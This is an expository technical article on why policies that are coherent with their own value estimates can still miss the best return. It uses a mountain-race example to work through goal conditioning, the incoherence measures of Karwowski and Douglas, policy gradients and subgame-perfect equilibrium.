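# Coherence without optimality: policies that agree with their own value estimates and still miss the best return

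## Policies, values and consistency with one's own future choices

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices in a row, and the value of an early choice depends on the later ones. For example, starting medical school is a good plan for someone only if they will finish. An agent that plans ahead therefore has to predict its own behavior as well as the world. Roughly, an agent is coherent when its choices agree with what it will actually do later. A coherent agent with a fixed goal often gets the best result available to it, but there are exceptions, some of them very simple.

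Suppose a woman is driving to the airport. The motorway takes thirty minutes if she leaves it at the right junction, but she always misses the junction, and the trip takes an hour and a half. The back road takes forty-five minutes whatever she does. She knows all this, so she takes the back road.

She seems consistent, because her decision follows from what she expects of herself, and what she expects is true. Whether she is doing as well as she can depends on what "can" means. If she is unable to read the signs, the right exit was never an option for her, and the back road is her best route. But if she could take the exit and just wouldn't, then a thirty-minute drive was open to her and she has settled for forty-five.

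Moral philosophers have long disagreed about cases like this. Holly Smith devised the standard example, Professor Procrastinate, in 1978, and it appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reader and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. If she agreed, she would not in fact write it. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. The two sides disagree about her obligation, but both accept that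 declining is her best move given how she would behave later, and that a better course was available.

Much of the philosophical writing on choice over time is about people whose preferences shift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a worker always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time a chance to save comes near. Odysseus expects the Sirens' song to lure him into danger, so he has his companions tie him to the mast. The driver, by contrast, wants to catch her plane throughout the trip, just as much at the junction as at home. When the goal is fixed, it is harder to see how a foresighted and consistent agent could still do worse than it could have done.

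### The mountain race

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent running a mountain race first chooses between a fast trail over the ridge and a slow one through the forest. Each trail forks once. On the ridge, the upper branch leads quickly to the finish and the lower branch ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches reach the finish late, and a late finish counts as a success only three times in four.

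| First choice | Second choice | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| ridge | up | 1 |
| ridge | down | 0 |
| forest | up | 3/4 |
| forest | down | 3/4 |

The agent always ends up on the trail it picks, and the only random element in the race is whether a late finish counts. The forest is therefore the safe choice, and the ridge is risky only because of the agent's own next move.

### States, policies and values

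The usual model for problems like this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has *states*, the situations in which the agent may find itself, and *actions*, the things it can do there. A transition rule fixes how likely each next state is after each action, and a *reward* is a number that the agent collects for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next, however the agent got there. In the race, the agent has something to decide in three states: at the start, on the ridge and in the forest. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Karwowski and Douglas's general theory uses the logarithms of success probabilities as rewards, which suits their "soft" version of the Q-function; ones and zeros are easier to begin with.)

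A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. For example, "start, choose the ridge, reach the ridge, go down" is a trajectory with a poor outcome.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. It is *deterministic* if it always picks the same action in a given state. With three states and two actions in each, the race has eight deterministic policies. A policy covers every state, including those it never reaches. A policy that always takes the forest trail still specifies what the agent would do on the ridge, just as there is a fact about what the driver would do at a junction she no longer passes.

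The *expected return* of a policy, J(π), is the average total reward it collects. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, this is the probability of success. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every fork takes the ridge half the time, where it succeeds with probability 1/2. Otherwise it takes the forest, where it succeeds with probability 3/4. Its expected return is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8. Many treatments also use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but this is unnecessary in a race of two moves.

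An *optimal policy* is a policy whose expected return no other policy exceeds. In the race, that means going over the ridge and then up, for a return of 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also gives a stricter definition, which requires the policy to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. Suppose one of the forest branches also ended in a chasm. A policy could go over the ridge and then up, winning every race, and still fail the stricter test because its unused entry for the forest would send the agent into the chasm. What an agent actually earns depends only on its return from the start, so the looser definition is the relevant comparison for coherence.

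Policies also have values at each point along the way. The *value* of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The *Q-function* of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on. Each is easy to compute from the other:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

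Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V over the states to which a may lead

For the coin-tossing agent, the ridge has a value of 1/2 and the forest a value of 3/4. Choosing the ridge gives no immediate reward, so Q(start, ridge) is also 1/2, and Q(start, forest) is 3/4. If the agent always went up on the ridge, Q(start, ridge) would be 1, and if it always went down, Q(start, ridge) would be 0. The mountain is the same in all three cases. A Q-function describes an environment together with a particular way of behaving in it, so the ridge has no definite value until the agent's policy is specified.

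An agent is *greedy* if it always chooses an action with the highest value under some stated Q-function. A Q-value counts the whole future, so "greedy" here does not mean short-sighted. The Q-function has to be stated because the greedy action depends on it. An agent that is greedy on the coin-tosser's values takes the forest (3/4 against 1/2), while one that is greedy on the values of somebody who always goes up takes the ridge (1 against 3/4).

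A *softmax* rule spreads an agent's choice across actions while favouring the better ones. It makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/δ), where δ > 0 is the *temperature*. If the ridge is worth 1 to an agent and the forest 3/4, the agent picks the ridge about 56% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 92% at 0.1, and practically always at 0.01. The rule becomes greedy as the temperature approaches zero, and the two choices become almost equally likely when it is very high.

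The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log(p/q), and it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose p describes an agent that always takes the forest, and q describes a rule that prescribes a coin toss between the forest and the ridge. The divergence of p from q is log 2, about 0.69, but the divergence of q from p is infinite because q sometimes picks the ridge and p never does. Karwowski and Douglas build their measure of incoherence, κ, from the KL divergence.

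### Acting on a forecast, forecasting well, and earning the most

To plan sensibly around its own behaviour, an agent must do at least two separate things. It must forecast that behaviour accurately, and it must act on the forecast. Earning the highest return is separate from both. In the race, an agent can do some of these things without doing the others.

| Agent | Expects to go, on the ridge | Would in fact go | First choice | Acts on its forecast | Forecast accurate | Return |
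|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | up | up | ridge | yes | yes | 1 |
| Resigned | down | down | forest | yes | yes | 3/4 |
| Underconfident | either way, evenly | up | forest | yes | no | 3/4 |
| Overconfident | up | down | ridge | yes | no | 0 |
| Perverse | up | up | forest | no | yes | 3/4 |
| Lucky | down | up | ridge | no | no | 1 |

The lucky agent shows that a top return proves very little about how an agent reached its decision. It expects to fall into the chasm, but it goes over the ridge anyway and gets the top return. The overconfident agent plans well except that it mispredicts its own future choices, and it gets the worst result in the table.

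Karwowski and Douglas study underconfidence in *goal conditioning*, a way of getting a policy out of a predictive model by asking which actions are likely, given that the agent reaches the goal. The model starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each action before anyone specifies a goal. Goal conditioning then evaluates which action leads to success if the agent's later choices follow the prior. But an agent that will use the conditioned policy at every step needs to know which action leads to success if its later choices follow that same policy.

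If the prior is a coin toss, the ridge leads to success with probability 1/2 and the forest with probability 3/4, so an agent that conditions on success at the start takes the ridge 40% of the time and the forest 60%. Once on the ridge, it conditions on success again and always goes up, because "down" never leads to success. The ridge is therefore worth 1 to this agent, but it chose as though the ridge were worth 1/2. Its return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.85, which is above the coin-tosser's 0.625 but below the best possible return of 1. If the agent knew how it would behave on the ridge and acted greedily on that information, it would take the ridge and succeed every time.

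The resigned agent is in the same position as the airport driver. It already knows how it will act, so more self-knowledge wouldn't help. Murphy distinguishes *policy evaluation*, which means working out the values of a given policy, from *policy optimization*, which means finding the best policy or its values. An agent can evaluate a bad policy perfectly. The resigned agent values the ridge at 0 and the forest at 3/4, and both values are correct for an agent that goes down when it reaches the ridge.

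A policy that is greedy on its own Q-function in every state is optimal, as Murphy notes. The resigned agent fails this condition in only one state. It is greedy at the start, where it prefers 3/4 to 0, and in the forest, where the branches tie and either choice is greedy. It is not greedy on the ridge, where it would go down, for 0, when going up is worth 1. Because it never reaches the ridge, it picks the action that its own correct values rate highest at every fork it does reach, yet it still loses one race in four.

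## How a policy's incoherence is measured

Researchers first measured incoherence in goal-conditioned agents, whose policies come from models trained on records of past behavior. For example, a *Decision Transformer* learns from sequences of moves labeled with their final result. To play, the user specifies a good result and makes each move the model predicts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same idea in language model training, where developers sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them.

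Write R = 1 for success, and let π be the policy behind the records. Goal conditioning replaces π with a new policy:

G(π)(a|s) = p_π(a | s, R = 1)

By Bayes' rule, this is

G(π)(a|s) = π(a|s) × p_π(R = 1 | s, a) / p_π(R = 1 | s)

The operator G comes from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). It scales the old probability of each action up or down according to how often that action led to success. Both success probabilities on the right are calculated with π making all the later choices.

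In the mountain race with a coin-tossing prior, the formula gives the ridge a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 5/8 = 2/5. Taking the ridge 40% of the time gives the agent its return of 0.85. The assumption that later choices follow the prior accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect return of 1.

Suppose the agent knew that the ridge was worth 1 to it and the forest 3/4, but still chose between them in proportion to those values. It would take the ridge 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. So the gap between 40% and 57% comes from misjudging its own future, and the gap between 57% and 100% comes from spreading its choices instead of always taking the ridge.

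Douglas and colleagues use a card game in which the misjudgment is larger. In each of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next. Opening with a diamond and then playing any heart loses. If the records come from players who choose at random, a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, against half of those who open with a heart. A third of the winners therefore opened with a diamond, and a model conditioned on winning does so a third of the time. After that opening it would never play a heart, because no winner who opened with a diamond did, so opening with a diamond is a sure win for this agent. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games.

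The problem grows with the length of the game. With ten rounds and the same payoffs, a random player who opens with a diamond needs nine more in a row to win, and the conditioned agent picks the winning opening once in 257 games. Douglas and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model is already right that a random player like those it learned from will probably lose after opening with a diamond.

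In both games, conditioning on success can hurt the agent only if the payoffs involve some luck. If every ending were a sure win or a sure loss, conditioning on success would rule out every move that made success impossible, and the agent would always win. The forest remains an option only because a late finish sometimes counts as a success. In a related result, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that a policy conditioned on a target score is optimal if nothing after the start is random, the target is the best achievable score, and the records contain runs that reach it. For example, if a late finish in the race always scored 3/4 of a point, conditioning on a full point would leave only "ridge, then up".

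Incoherence can be confused with *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without the expert's information, sees only choices that led to the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, which is not evidence of where the prize is. The delusion is an error about a fact settled before the model acted, whereas an incoherent agent can know every fact about its environment and still be wrong about what it will do later.

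### The 2024 definition

Douglas and colleagues measured incoherence by how far conditioning on success moves a policy:

κ(π) = Σₛ KL( G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) )

For the coin-tossing agent in the race, the divergence is 0.02 at the start, where the choice goes from 50:50 to 40:60. It is 0.69 on the ridge, where the choice goes from 50:50 to always going up, and zero in the forest, where both branches are equally good. The total is 0.71.

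The definition applies only to policies with *full support*, which give every action a nonzero probability in every state. This condition is needed because the formula for G multiplies each action's old probability by a factor, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. If it can succeed at all, all its successes come from that action, so conditioning on success returns the same policy.

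The underconfident agent from the race always chooses the forest, although it would go up if it ever found itself on the ridge. All its recorded successes therefore began in the forest. Conditioning on success doesn't change its policy, so the formula gives it an incoherence of zero even though it is passing up a sure win. The result would be the same if the forest trail succeeded once in a thousand tries.

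Russo measures this effect in each state by the *action-influence*, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the success probabilities, taken over the actions the policy would draw. At the start of the race, the coin-tosser's actions succeed with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4. The mean is 5/8 and the standard deviation is 1/8, so the action-influence is (1/5)² = 0.04. Russo proves that the action-influence equals how far conditioning moves the policy in that state, measured by another standard divergence (χ²). It also equals the relative gain in the chance of success from making that change in that state alone, which here is 4%, from 0.625 to 0.65. A deterministic policy draws only one action, so its action-influence is zero. A policy that conditioning leaves unchanged may therefore have nothing left to improve, or it may never try other actions.

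Requiring full support removes the exact zeros, but a policy can still have near-zero incoherence and miss the best return. If the underconfident agent takes the ridge once in a thousand races, and slips and goes down the ridge once in a thousand visits, it has full support. Its incoherence by the 2024 formula is then about 0.001, but it still wins only about three races in four.

The restriction also means that almost no policy counts as coherent. For a full-support policy, κ is zero only if all actions in each state have the same chance of success. Working backward from the last move shows that this can happen only in a task where every policy does equally well. In any other task, a full-support policy's κ can approach zero but never reach it. Douglas and colleagues were mostly interested in approaching zero by applying G repeatedly, which also leads to an optimal policy. Policies in their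 account therefore approached coherence and optimality together, which made the measure poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

### The 2025 definition

Karwowski and Douglas changed the definition to better distinguish coherence from optimality. Their new measure still compares a policy with a second policy derived from it, but the second now comes from the agent's values alone, without multiplying by the first policy's action probabilities. An action the agent never takes can then turn out to be the one it should take.

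They begin with rewards that are never positive, and read exp r(s, a) as the probability that a step goes right. A run succeeds if all its steps go right. In the race, the first move has reward 0, since nothing can go wrong there. Going up on the ridge has reward log 1 = 0, going down has log 0 = −∞, and either forest branch has log 3/4, about −0.29. The soft value functions of a policy π are then

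V(s) = log Σₐ π(a|s) · exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log of the average of exp V(s′) over the next states s′

Taking exponentials of these equations removes the logarithms and leaves the ordinary rules for combining probabilities. At the last step, exp Q is the probability that the step goes right. One step earlier, it is the probability that the current step goes right times the average probability that the remaining step does, and so on back to the start. So Q(s, a) is the logarithm of the probability of success if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards.

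It matters that the average in V is taken over the agent's own policy, π. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a more common version that averages over a fixed prior, usually a uniform one. With a uniform prior, the soft value of the ridge is log 1/2 for every agent, including one that would always go up. An agent gets this value by assuming that its later choices follow the training data. With π in place of the prior, the ridge is worth log 1 to an agent that always goes up and log 0 to an agent that always goes down.

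Values alone don't determine choices, so Karwowski and Douglas add a choice rule f, which turns the values of the available actions into probabilities. They require f to be *order-respecting*. Raising an action's value must never lower its share or raise the share of any other action, and an action must never get a smaller share than one with a lower value. Softmax at any temperature qualifies, and so does always picking the top action. The *f-soft policy* of π is what the rule prescribes when it is given π's own soft values:

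π^{Q,f}(·|s) ∝ f( Q(s, ·) )

The conditions on f are weak enough to allow a rule that ignores the values and gives every action equal probability. Under that rule the coin-tosser is perfectly coherent, so a measure of incoherence means little unless the reader knows which f it uses.

Incoherence is then the KL divergence between the runs that π produces and the runs that its f-soft policy would produce. Writing ξ for a run,

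κ_f(π) = KL( π(ξ) ‖ π^{Q,f}(ξ) )

Comparing whole runs sounds laborious, but the expression simplifies. The probability of a run is a product, with one factor for each choice by the policy and one for each response of the environment. Both policies face the same environment, so its factors cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over steps:

κ_f(π) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π^{Q,f}(·|sₜ) ) ]

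The average E is taken over the states the agent visits at step t when it follows π. A state that the agent visits in half its runs counts half as much as one it always visits, and a state it never visits doesn't count. The 2024 formula instead gave every state the same weight.

For softmax at a temperature of 1, the rule makes each action's probability proportional to its chance of success. The table shows the results for five policies in the race under that rule and under the greedy rule. All five toss a coin in the forest, where the branches tie. The greedy rule splits ties evenly.

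| Policy | Probability of success | κ, softmax at temperature 1 | κ, greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss everywhere | 0.625 | infinite | infinite |
| Goal-conditioned: ridge 2/5, then up | 0.85 | 0.06 | infinite |
| Ridge, then up | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Forest; would go up on the ridge | 0.75 | 0.85 | infinite |
| Forest; would go down on the ridge | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The infinities appear whenever a policy sometimes takes an action that the rule never takes. For example, the coin-tosser goes down on the ridge in a quarter of its races, which the rule never does.

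The underconfident agent, in the fourth row, no longer counts as coherent under either rule, because it never goes to the ridge even though its own soft values rate the ridge above the forest. Even the best policy in the table has an incoherence of 0.56 under softmax, because a softmax agent with the same values would take the forest three times in seven. The resigned agent, in the last row, scores zero under both rules although it misses the best return. Its one bad choice is on the ridge, which has a weight of zero because the agent never visits it.

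Karwowski and Douglas also tested whether the new measure correlates with the mistake that motivated it. They generated 140 small random decision problems, with between 4 and 122 states. In each one, they counted how often the best action under a random policy's values differed from the truly best action, which directly measures how often an agent would go wrong by expecting its later choices to be random. They then conditioned the random policy on success and computed the resulting policy's incoherence at a temperature of 1. The correlation was real but loose, at 0.395 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.526). It held only for temperatures near 1, which is another reason to state the choice rule along with the result.

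### Building a coherent policy

A coherent policy has to agree with values that depend on the policy itself, which looks circular. Karwowski and Douglas address this with *iterated f-coherence*. They start from any policy, compute its soft Q-function, and replace the policy in every state with what f prescribes. They then repeat both steps with the new policy.

In a task of T steps, the policy stops changing after at most T rounds. At the last step there are no later choices, so the soft Q-function is just the reward, and the first round fixes the policy there permanently. The values one step earlier depend on the policy only at the last step, so the second round fixes the policy for that earlier step too. Each further round fixes the policy for at least one more step, working backward. This holds even when outcomes are random, as long as each state belongs to a single step, as it does in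 the race.

Suppose the agent starts from the coin toss and uses softmax at a temperature of 1. After the first round, it takes the ridge 2/5 of the time and always goes up once it is there. The second round uses the corrected value of the ridge, and the agent now takes the ridge 4/7 of the time and wins 25/28 of its races, or about 89%. A third round changes nothing. With the greedy rule, the first round produces the underconfident agent, which would go up on the ridge but chooses the forest. After the second round, it takes the ridge and wins every race.

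With the greedy rule, the procedure finds an optimal policy here, even though the resigned agent, which wins only three races in four, is also coherent under that rule. The procedure corrects the policy in every state, including those the agent would never reach, whereas κ_f checks only the states the agent visits. This difference matters most for deterministic policies, which can leave large parts of a task unvisited. If the environment is also deterministic and f picks the top action, coherence for such a policy means being greedy with respect to its own soft Q-function.

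## Deterministic policies that are greedy on their own soft Q-function

The resigned agent is coherent under the greedy rule but wins only three races in four. Karwowski and Douglas prove in their Proposition 4.8 that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment is coherent under the greedy rule exactly when it is greedy on its own soft Q-function. An older argument shows that a policy that is greedy on its own Q-function is optimal. The two results are compatible because the older argument assumes greedy choices in every state, while coherence requires them only in the states the agent visits.

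### When soft values are ordinary values

The soft Q-function takes the exponentials of future values, averages them, and takes the logarithm of the result. If nothing is random, each average is over a single possibility, and the exponential and logarithm cancel. Suppose the policy always picks the action π(s) in state s, and action a always leads to the same next state s′. Then

V(s) = log exp Q(s, π(s)) = Q(s, π(s))

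Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log exp V(s′) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

These are the equations for ordinary values, so the soft and ordinary Q(s, a) are both the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

The race fits this description, because the luck in a late finish is part of the reward and has no effect on where the agent goes next. Since a higher probability always has a higher logarithm, the deterministic policy with the highest total reward is also the one most likely to succeed. (Random moves by the agent or the environment can separate those two goals.)

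### The proof of Proposition 4.8

The proposition assumes a choice rule f that is order-respecting and puts all its probability on the best action whenever one action is strictly best.

Suppose first that the policy is coherent, so κ = 0. Incoherence is a weighted sum of KL divergences, which are never negative, so it is zero only if the policy matches the rule in every state with positive weight. The rule gives no probability to actions that aren't best, so in those states the policy is greedy, picking the best action or one of those tied for best.

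If the policy is greedy, the divergence is zero. Where one action is strictly best, the policy and the rule both pick it. Where several actions tie, Karwowski and Douglas choose f so that it breaks the tie the way the policy does.

Their treatment of ties doesn't fit their own definition. An order-respecting rule must give equal shares to equal values, so it has to split a two-way tie evenly. A deterministic policy diverges from an even split by log 2. An agent that always takes the upper branch in the forest would get that score even though its habit is harmless. Letting the rule follow the policy at ties fixes the problem, but the rule is then no longer order-respecting. It may also have to depend on the state as well as the values, because a policy can go up at one tie and down at another with identical values.

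The more important slip is in the first half of the proof, where Karwowski and Douglas fix an arbitrary state and conclude that the policy is greedy there. But κ = 0 implies nothing about a state with zero weight. With ties broken to match the policy, the proof supports the slightly different statement that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment is coherent under the greedy rule exactly when it is greedy on its own Q-function *in every state it visits*.

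### Why greedy choices in every state are enough

In a task with a fixed number of steps, let π be a policy that is greedy on its own Q-function in every state. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward any policy can collect from state s onward.

At the last step, Q(s, a) is just the reward, so the greedy action collects the highest reward available and V(s) = V\*(s).

One step earlier, every possible next state s′ already satisfies V(s′) = V\*(s′). So

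Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′)

This is the most any policy can collect after taking a. The greedy action has the largest such total, so V(s) = V\*(s) at this step as well. Repeating the argument for each earlier step shows that π is optimal. The textbook chapters *Sequential Games* (2026) contain a more general version for a player who has only probabilistic beliefs about what others will do.

The induction requires V(s′) = V\*(s′) in every next state, including states π never enters. The resigned agent's policy fails this condition on the ridge.

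### The ridge that the agent never visits

Take the resigned agent, and let it always go up in the forest so that its policy is deterministic. Its Q-values are as follows.

| State | Visited | Q of each action | Choice | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | always | ridge: log 0 = −∞; forest: log 3/4 | forest | yes |
| forest | always | up: log 3/4; down: log 3/4 | up | yes, a tie |
| ridge | never | up: log 1 = 0; down: log 0 = −∞ | down | no |

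With ties broken to match, the start and the forest each contribute zero to κ. The divergence on the ridge is infinite but has zero weight, so κ = 0.

The policy would still lose the races without the tie in the forest. If the lower branch there succeeded only 74% of the time, the upper branch would be strictly best, and κ would be zero however the rule broke ties. The forest's chance of success could also be much lower, since any chance is better than a ridge with none. A coherent policy can therefore fall almost as far short of the best return as the task allows.

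The race has eight deterministic policies. Four are coherent under the greedy rule with matching tie-breaks, and two of those four take the forest. In longer tasks, the inferior policies can far outnumber the optimal ones. In the ten-round card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, ten diamonds win for sure, an opening heart wins half the time, and a heart after an opening diamond loses. An agent that opens with a heart still has a policy for the nine choices it would face after opening with a diamond. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to set those choices, counting only situations in which every earlier card was a diamond. Only one of them wins, and with any of the other 511, opening with a heart is the coherent choice.

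These examples also show that κ depends on more than an agent's behavior. The underconfident agent, which would go up on the ridge, also takes the forest every time. Its runs can look exactly like the resigned agent's, but its incoherence under the greedy rule is infinite.

### Which unvisited states matter

An agent doesn't have to visit every state for coherence to guarantee the best return. To see which ones matter, compare its policy π with a rival policy π′. Let Q and V be the values of π, and add up Q(s, a) − V(s) over the steps of the rival's run. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), the value of each next state cancels against the following term. What remains is the rival's total reward minus V(start), so

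J(π′) − J(π) = Σ [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ], summed along the run of π′

In the race, this is easier with success probabilities than with logarithms. A finish over the ridge counts as 1 and a late finish as 3/4. The rival, "ridge, then up", first makes a move that the resigned agent values at 0 instead of 3/4, a change of −3/4. It then goes up on the ridge, which is worth 1 instead of the 0 the resigned agent would have got there, a change of +1. The total is +1/4, which is the difference between the rival's success probability of 1 and the resigned agent's 3/4.

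If π is coherent, no term can be positive in a state that π visits. A rival policy can therefore beat π only through a positive term in a state that π never visits. So a coherent policy is optimal if it visits every state on the path of some optimal policy. The resigned agent would have to visit the ridge, but it could leave other parts of the mountain unexplored.

Even a very rare visit is enough. Suppose one race in a million starts on the ridge. The resigned agent's incoherence is now one millionth of infinity, which is infinity. Its success rate has hardly changed, but it can no longer count as coherent. (It matters that the organizers put the agent there. If the agent itself sometimes slipped onto the ridge from the start, the slip would already be an action that the greedy rule never takes, and κ would be infinite for that reason alone.)

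With softmax, a rare visit can have very little effect on κ. If the lower branch on the ridge let one runner in a thousand through, the mistake on the ridge would have a divergence of about 6.9 at a temperature of 1 and would add only 0.000007 to κ. At a temperature of 0.01, it would add about 0.0007. The contribution still grows without limit as the temperature falls, but it would be too small to notice in a single measurement at an ordinary temperature.

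The same problem affects *policy gradient* methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly making small changes in the direction that raises the return fastest. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the ridge, and q the probability that it goes up once there. Its success probability is

J = p·q + (1 − p)·3/4

Raising q increases J at a rate of p, and raising p increases it at a rate of q − 3/4. For the resigned agent, p and q are both zero, so changing q has no effect, raising p lowers J, and the method stops. But if a few races start on the ridge, J always rises with q. The agent learns to go up, and once q passes 3/4 it also starts to favor the ridge.

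Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, explicitly assume this kind of varied start. For discounted tasks, they require the starting distribution to cover every part of the task that an optimal policy visits. The method then has no inferior stopping points in a finite task, provided it can use any stochastic policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that without this assumption, a small gradient can mean that a policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could improve. The paper gives an example with a chain of states, in which a policy takes the useful action less than a quarter of the time. The mismatch between its visits and an optimal policy's then grows at least in proportion to 4ᴴ, where H measures the length of the chain, and 4ᴴ is about a million when H = 10.

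### A necessary condition for optimality

Karwowski and Douglas show in Corollary 4.15 that if a policy is optimal, its softmax incoherence κ_δ stays finite as the temperature δ goes to zero.

For a fixed Q-function, as the temperature goes to zero, softmax approaches a policy π₀ that chooses evenly among the greedy actions. In this limit, the incoherence is the sum of KL(π ‖ π₀) over the states that π visits. Each KL term is infinite if π ever takes an action that π₀ never takes in that state, and finite otherwise. So the incoherence stays finite exactly when every action π takes in the states it visits is greedy on its own Q-function.

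An optimal policy must pass this test. If it sometimes took a worse action in a state it visits, replacing that action with a greedy one and changing nothing else would raise the value of that state. Since the agent reaches the state with positive probability, the chance of success would rise too.

The table gives κ_δ for three policies in the race, all of which toss a coin in the forest.

| Policy | δ = 1 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | Limit | Success |
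|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, then up | 0.56 | 0.05 | nearly 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest; would go up on the ridge | 0.85 | 2.93 | 28.8 | infinite | 3/4 |
| Forest; would go down on the ridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The test correctly rejects the underconfident agent in the second row but doesn't reject the resigned agent in the third, whose incoherence is zero at every temperature. Karwowski and Douglas note that the condition is not sufficient. They give the same reason, which is that a policy may put zero weight on the first move it would need.

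Their printed proof appears to contain a misprint. They write that KL(π ‖ π₀) is finite if and only if π uses every action that π₀ uses, but the condition should be that π₀ uses every action that π uses.

Two cases show that this matters. On the ridge, the coin-tosser uses both actions, so it satisfies the printed condition, yet its divergence is infinite because π₀ never goes down. If the race is changed so that both branches on the ridge lead to a quick finish, an agent that always goes over the ridge and then up is optimal, and its divergence on the ridge is only log 2. But it fails the printed condition because it never uses the lower branch. Taken literally, the condition would require an optimal agent to randomize at every tie. The corollary is still true, and reversing the inclusion fixes the proof.

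### An agent's successive selves

In game theory, this gap is the difference between a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which this holds from every point in the game, including points that nobody reaches. These ideas apply to one agent if we treat each decision point as a separate player. The players all have the same payoff because they are the same agent at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein, in a 1997 article on imperfect recall, trace this approach to Robert Strotz's work in 1956.

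In the race, the starting self picks a trail, and the ridge self picks a branch if the agent reaches the ridge. Their shared chance of success is as follows.

| | Ridge self goes down | Ridge self goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting self takes the forest | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Starting self takes the ridge | 0 | 1 |

"Forest, down" is a Nash equilibrium. If only the starting self switches, the chance of success falls from 3/4 to 0. If only the ridge self switches, the chance stays at 3/4, because the agent never reaches the ridge. Both selves would have to switch to raise it to 1. In a deterministic race like this, the deterministic policies that are coherent under the greedy rule, with matching tie-breaks, are exactly the Nash equilibria among the agent's selves.

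"Forest, down" isn't subgame perfect, because the ridge self would do better to go up if it had the chance. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that when the agent forgets nothing, every subgame perfect equilibrium among its selves corresponds to an optimal strategy. They also define a weaker condition that applies only to selves who move with positive probability. They prove that every optimal strategy meets this condition, but the resigned agent meets it too.

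In games between different people, an equilibrium like this usually depends on a threat. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) gives the example of two people dividing two apples. One proposes a division, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less than both apples. The proposer then gets nothing whatever they offer, so offering both apples is a best reply, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because a responder who was offered one apple would lose it by refusing.

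The responder benefits from that threat. In the race, the ridge self's readiness to go down works like a threat that deters the starting self from the ridge, but the two selves share a payoff and would both be better off without the threat.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Checking a policy for subgame perfection only requires considering changes to one action at a time. This is the *one-shot deviation principle*, which Debraj Ray's lecture slides *More On Extensive Form Games* credit to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. In a finite task, if a policy isn't optimal from every state, there is some state where changing only the action taken there would improve the return from that state onward.

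To prove this, Osborne and Rubinstein consider all the plans that improve on the policy from some state and choose one that differs from the policy in the fewest places. The change at the last of those places must be an improvement in itself, because otherwise undoing it would give a plan that is at least as good and has fewer differences.

The resigned agent's policy differs from the better plan, "ridge, then up", in two places. The single change that helps is the later one, on the ridge, where going up raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. Similarly, if the agent in the card game would play several hearts after an opening diamond, correcting an early one achieves nothing, because a later heart still loses the game. Correcting the last heart turns a certain loss from that point into a certain win.

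The principle requires searching every state. *Sequential Games* also defines optimality by comparing whole plans, and its results show how the choice of comparison matters.

| | Change one action | Change the whole plan from there on |
|---|---|---|
| Check visited states only | May miss the best return | Guarantees the best return from the start |
| Check every state | Guarantees the best return from every state | Guarantees the best return from every state |

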